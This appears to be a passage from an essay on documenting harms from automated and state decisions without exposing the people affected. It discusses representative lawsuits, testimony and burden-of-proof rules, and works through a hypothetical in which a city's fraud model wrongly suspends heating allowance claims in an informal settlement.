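Some communities have found ways to let members disagree about being counted. In 2016 the Mohawk Council of Akwesasne, on Canada's border with the US, asked residents online whether to admit census takers. More than 69% of those who replied said yes, according to Indian Time's *Voluntary Participation for Statistics Canada Census 2016 in Akwesasne* (2016). The council let the census go ahead but left each household free to refuse. The online poll may not have represented everyone, but its result did not bind households that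 disagreed.

### Representatives and witnesses

Organisations can also sue so that the people harmed don't have to identify themselves. The plaintiffs in the IRS case were groups including the Center for Taxpayer Rights, and the appeals court accepted that they had standing, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Affirms Injunction Against IRS-ICE Data Sharing*. An immigrant afraid of deportation could hardly have sued the tax agency in her own name. The case also produced a count, because the IRS knew how many records it had shared.

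That figure came from a defendant that kept good records, and the plaintiffs first had to find out about the policy. Winning a case may not end the practice either. In 1998 a Bavarian association of Sinti and Roma, the Zentralrat and two Auschwitz survivors brought constitutional cases against the use of ethnic labels in police records. Stiftung Bayerische Gedenkstätten's *Looking back. Looking ahead. 2020-2025* reports that new cases of special registration were still coming to light in 2019.

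Representation can also work against the people represented. An organisation may settle for too little, keep much of the money or claim to speak for people who disagree with it. A court can reduce these risks by checking settlements and letting people opt out, but people can only opt out if they know about the case.

Sworn testimony can replace a document when nobody has one, but it protects witnesses only if making the statement is safe. The US tax proposal does not meet that condition. Filers would need no papers to tick the box, but Sweet explains that an immigrant without permission to work would have to disclose that, commit a felony by lying or stop filing. The Treasury has not said whether it would share the answers with immigration officials. If many people stopped filing, tax records would cover fewer of them, so a question designed to improve checking could worsen an undercount.

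A witness can usually describe a harm without disclosing her legal status. "Our payments stopped in March" reveals much less than "I have no right to live here." Courts have experience weighing spoken evidence where documents don't exist. The Supreme Court of Canada ruled in *Delgamuukw v British Columbia* (1997) that judges must put Indigenous oral histories on an equal footing with historical documents in land claims. Judges still have to assess whether an account is reliable. Similar accounts given independently are more convincing than a statement that witnesses prepared together, and a community leader may pressure witnesses to agree.

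### When the other side holds the records

The person harmed by an automated decision often has no documents, while the organisation that made it has a complete file. Rules on the burden of proof can account for this. Under the EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000, once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the other side must prove that it did not discriminate. The EU's product liability directive of 2024 covers software, and lets courts presume that a product was defective if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and covers injury and property damage but not a cancelled benefit.

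Appeals Centre Europe applies the same idea when it issues default decisions against platforms that send no files, but it cannot enforce them. So there is fairly good evidence that such a rule lets cases proceed that would otherwise fail, but much less evidence that it gets people what they are owed.

Shifting the burden of proof works only if the claimant can establish the first few facts, which is difficult for someone who has seen only her own refusal. It also lets weak claims succeed when the organisation has lost its files or is too busy to search them. An organisation that loses whenever it can't produce a record is also likely to keep more records about everybody. Limiting how long it may keep them would help, but would also shorten the time people have to claim.

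### An invented settlement

Suppose 400 households live on land to which no one holds title, in a settlement with no addresses and no legal personality. Of these households, 150 claim a city heating allowance, all using a nearby clinic as their postal address. The city's fraud model treats many claims from one address as a sign of organised fraud, and suspends 120 of the 150 claims. Ten of the suspended claims are second claims by people who already get the allowance, and the other 110 are genuine. Among the city's other 19,850 claims, the model suspends 5%. The appeal form asks for proof of address, so only four of the settlement's households manage to appeal, and the city records four complaints from the settlement.

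Suppose a charity sets up a reporting scheme. Volunteers give each household in the settlement a numbered card that lets it make one report, by phone or in person. Each report records which payment stopped, in which month, and whether the household has its own postal address, but not a name. Seventy of the 120 suspended households report, and the charity receives 500 reports from the whole city. The settlement makes up 0.75% of claims and 14% of reports, nearly 19 times its expected share. Households that volunteers have visited are probably more likely than others to report a stopped payment, but they would have to be nearly 19 times as likely as average to explain the whole gap.

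Second, imagine that a registered legal aid group brings one claim for everyone using the clinic's address whose payments the city suspended. The clinic's manager and two residents testify that separate households use the address. The tribunal decides that this is enough to shift the burden of proof, so the city must justify each suspension from its own files within 30 days or resume the payments. The city finds evidence against eight of the ten fraudulent claims, so it restores 112 payments, two of them wrongly.

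| | Anonymous reports to a charity | One claim by a legal aid group |
|---|---|---|
| What goes on record | 70 reports of stopped payments | 120 suspensions, of which 8 stand and 112 do not |
| Who can check it | The charity, by revisiting households | The tribunal and both parties, from the city's files |
| Personal data exposed | The charity's list of which household has which card | The names of three witnesses |
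| Who gets paid | Nobody, unless the city acts on the pattern | 112 households |

The charity's list is the weak point of the first design. If seven of the 70 households' reports were false, volunteers who revisited 20 households at random would have a 92% chance of finding at least one. But they can only revisit households if the charity keeps the list, and immigration officials or a developer who wants the land might try to get it. The charity could destroy the list after the check, but then nobody else could verify the count. Even without the list, the city might be able to work out exactly where people live from a published figure for "households with no postal address".

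The second design creates no new list, because the city already holds all 120 files. But officials will read those files closely, so the tribunal would have to forbid them to use what they find for any other purpose. The IRS case shows that someone must enforce such a ban.

The tribunal's count is more accurate than the charity's but covers only people who applied. The other 250 households had cards too, so some might report that they qualified for the allowance but were afraid to claim it after hearing what had happened to their neighbours, which no one could learn from the city's files. The charity's reports could also give the legal aid group its first evidence that the model was suspending most of the settlement's claims, which no single household could have known.

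The result depends heavily on how many of the flagged claims were genuine. Suppose 110 of the 120 were fraudulent. The charity would see the same pattern in its reports, because people tend to report a stopped payment whether or not they were entitled to it. Under the second design, a city that missed the 30-day deadline would have to resume payments to 110 fraudulent claimants. Before making a default order, the tribunal could limit the damage by having someone from outside the city government visit a random sample of the households. Residents would have to open the door to a stranger but would not have to register.
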